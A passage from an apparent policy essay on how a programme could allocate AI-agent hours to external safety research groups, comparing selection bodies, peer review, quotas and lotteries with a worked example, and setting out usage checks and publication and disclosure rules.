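A government agency could force a developer to accept its choices, but it might shut out the government's critics. Its mandate could also bias its choices unintentionally. The US government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, as Hurel and colleagues note, so CAISI officials might prefer a project on weaknesses in Chinese models to one on verifying an international slowdown.

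An independent panel of experts would be better at recognising good research. Bucknall and Trager suggested that a board separate from the company's own research weigh the costs and benefits of each project. They also considered an outside intermediary between developers and researchers, but warned that it could violate competition law or concentrate power in the leading companies.

The field is so small that most qualified reviewers will have worked with, funded or competed against some applicants. If they all stepped aside, reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as computer security and statistics, could fill some of the places. Panels are also slow, because they have to find reviewers and arrange meetings. Staff could approve small requests within days and leave the large ones to the panel.

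Letting funders choose who gets the capacity would require few new institutions, since they already examine groups' plans and budgets. They can also pay the people who check the agents' work. But a small number of donors support much of the field, so a group that fell out with one could lose both its salary funding and its access to agents. A funder also can't make a developer honour its choices unless the two have a contract.

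The best arrangement would probably divide the power to choose projects. A panel could rank them on merit, the developer could object only on specific security grounds and before a deadline, and a public body could hear appeals. The programme could publish yearly figures on who applied, who succeeded and how often the developer objected. A developer that objected to half of the groups that had criticised it and a tenth of the others would have to explain why.

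### Dividing the hours

Observatories and supercomputer centres mostly allocate time by peer review. Astronomers propose projects, a panel of other astronomers ranks them, and the observatory schedules the highest-ranked ones until no telescope time is left. Reviewers can reward promising ideas, but they also tend to trust names they recognise. Since 2018, reviewers for the Hubble Space Telescope have judged proposals without seeing the applicants' names. Anonymous review would be harder in AI safety, where reviewers can often guess who wrote a proposal from its topic.

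Equal quotas require no judgment of merit, but some groups will get hours they can't use. In a lottery, every group that passes vetting has a chance, whatever reviewers think of its topic. New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots for some of its grants in 2013. An auction would give the hours to the highest bidders, which would favour groups with rich donors. Groups could instead bid with equal numbers of points, which they could save for the quarter when they most needed agents.

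Whichever rule a programme chooses, it should reassign unused time, because idle agent-hours can't be recovered. Some supercomputer centres take hours back from projects that fall behind, and a programme for agents could do this every two weeks. Recipients might then run pointless jobs to keep their allocation. To discourage this, the programme could promise that returning hours early wouldn't hurt a group's next application.

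Suppose five invented groups share 130,000 agent-hours for one quarter, about what a 1% share of Anthropic's active agent-hours would provide. Together they request 165,000. The monitor lab has the fewest staff of the four teams but asks for the most hours, because its problem can be scored automatically.

| Group | Hours requested | Reviewers' rank | Peer review | Equal quotas, with unused hours reassigned | Lottery, on average |
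|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation nonprofit (17 people) | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 37,500 | 30,200 |
| Monitor lab (5 people) | 70,000 | 2 | 70,000 | 37,500 | 60,200 |
| University group (6 people) | 30,000 | 3 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 21,400 |
| Independent researcher | 5,000 | 4 | 0 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Slowdown-verification group (9 people) | 20,000 | 5 | 0 | 20,000 | 14,800 |

Under peer review, the programme fills requests in order of rank until the hours run out. Under equal quotas, every group starts with 26,000 hours. The independent researcher and the verification group need less than that and return 27,000 hours between them, which the programme divides among the other three. The university group reaches its full request, and the two largest groups each end up with c hours:

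2c + 30,000 + 20,000 + 5,000 = 130,000, so c = 37,500

In the lottery, the programme draws the groups in random order and fills each request in turn until the hours run out. The last column gives the average over all 120 possible orders, rounded to the nearest hundred.

Under peer review, the evaluation nonprofit and the monitor lab get everything they asked for, and the verification group gets nothing, perhaps because reviewers find its topic odd. Under equal quotas, the three groups with the smallest requests get everything they asked for, and the monitor lab gets just over half of its request. The lottery favours the monitor lab, because the group that asks for the most hours also gets the most when it is drawn early. The verification group gets about three-quarters of its request on average in the lottery, but it gets nothing in one draw out of four.

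A lottery like this also rewards inflated requests. The programme could limit each group's requests for open questions to what its staff can check. By the earlier estimate, one researcher can check the output of about 180 agent-hours a week, so 17 people could check about 40,000 agent-hours in a quarter.

Combining the rules would soften their effects. For instance, the programme could give each vetted group up to 5,000 hours without review and then fill the remaining requests by rank. The verification group and the independent researcher would each get 5,000 hours instead of none, reducing the university group's share from 20,000 hours to 10,000. The programme could use the lottery only for proposals that reviewers can't tell apart.

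### Checks on use

A recipient could use its hours to attack someone, resell them, or do capability research for a company. Logs would reveal much of this, and Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing sessions and watching for unusual patterns. But if the developer's staff read every log, they could watch a group look for evidence against the company. Instead, an automated monitor could scan every session, and a person would read only those it flagged. The panel or an auditor could then compare a random sample of sessions with the groups' project plans.

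The rules also need to define distillation precisely. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and a competitor can use it to copy a model's abilities. Hurel and colleagues recommend banning recipients from collecting data for distillation, but a safety group that trains a small monitor on transcripts of an agent's work is doing something similar. The agreement could allow such training up to a stated volume, as long as the group didn't use the transcripts to build a general-purpose model.

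If the developer sees an attack in progress, it should be able to suspend the account at once. It should then have to justify the suspension to the panel within a few days, because otherwise it could silence a critic by claiming to have seen something suspicious. Recipients who discovered that a model had a dangerous ability would have to report it privately to the developer within an agreed number of hours. In return, the agreement would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, as Hurel and colleagues suggest.

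### What recipients may say

Disputes between embedded evaluators and developers about publication mostly concern confidential facts about the company and its models. Groups that only use a model learn fewer of these facts, so there is less reason to restrict what they publish. Bucknall and Trager expected that researchers given sensitive information about a model might have to accept limits on publishing, and advised them to consider this before applying.

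Some groups may also be unsure whether they can disclose their special access at all. In the discussion under Nardo's post, a METR researcher who develops evaluation methods guessed at what METR would do if a company refused it access before a model's release. METR would probably say nothing publicly until the release, and meanwhile complain to the company about any rules it was breaking. The researcher thought METR would also tell the government if the lack of access meant it couldn't rule out an imminent catastrophe.

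Informal practices like these leave other groups unsure what they could ask for. A public register of agent-hours would be fairer. It could list each recipient, its hours, the model and the filters that apply to it, but would leave out the names of the people who hold credentials. The EU's regulators already publish an overview of each data request they send to a platform. Thieves could still use the register to choose targets, but the best-known groups are obvious targets already.

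Recipients and rejected applicants should also be free to say that a developer refused or withdrew their access. Otherwise, readers of the register couldn't tell whether a missing group never applied or the developer turned it away.
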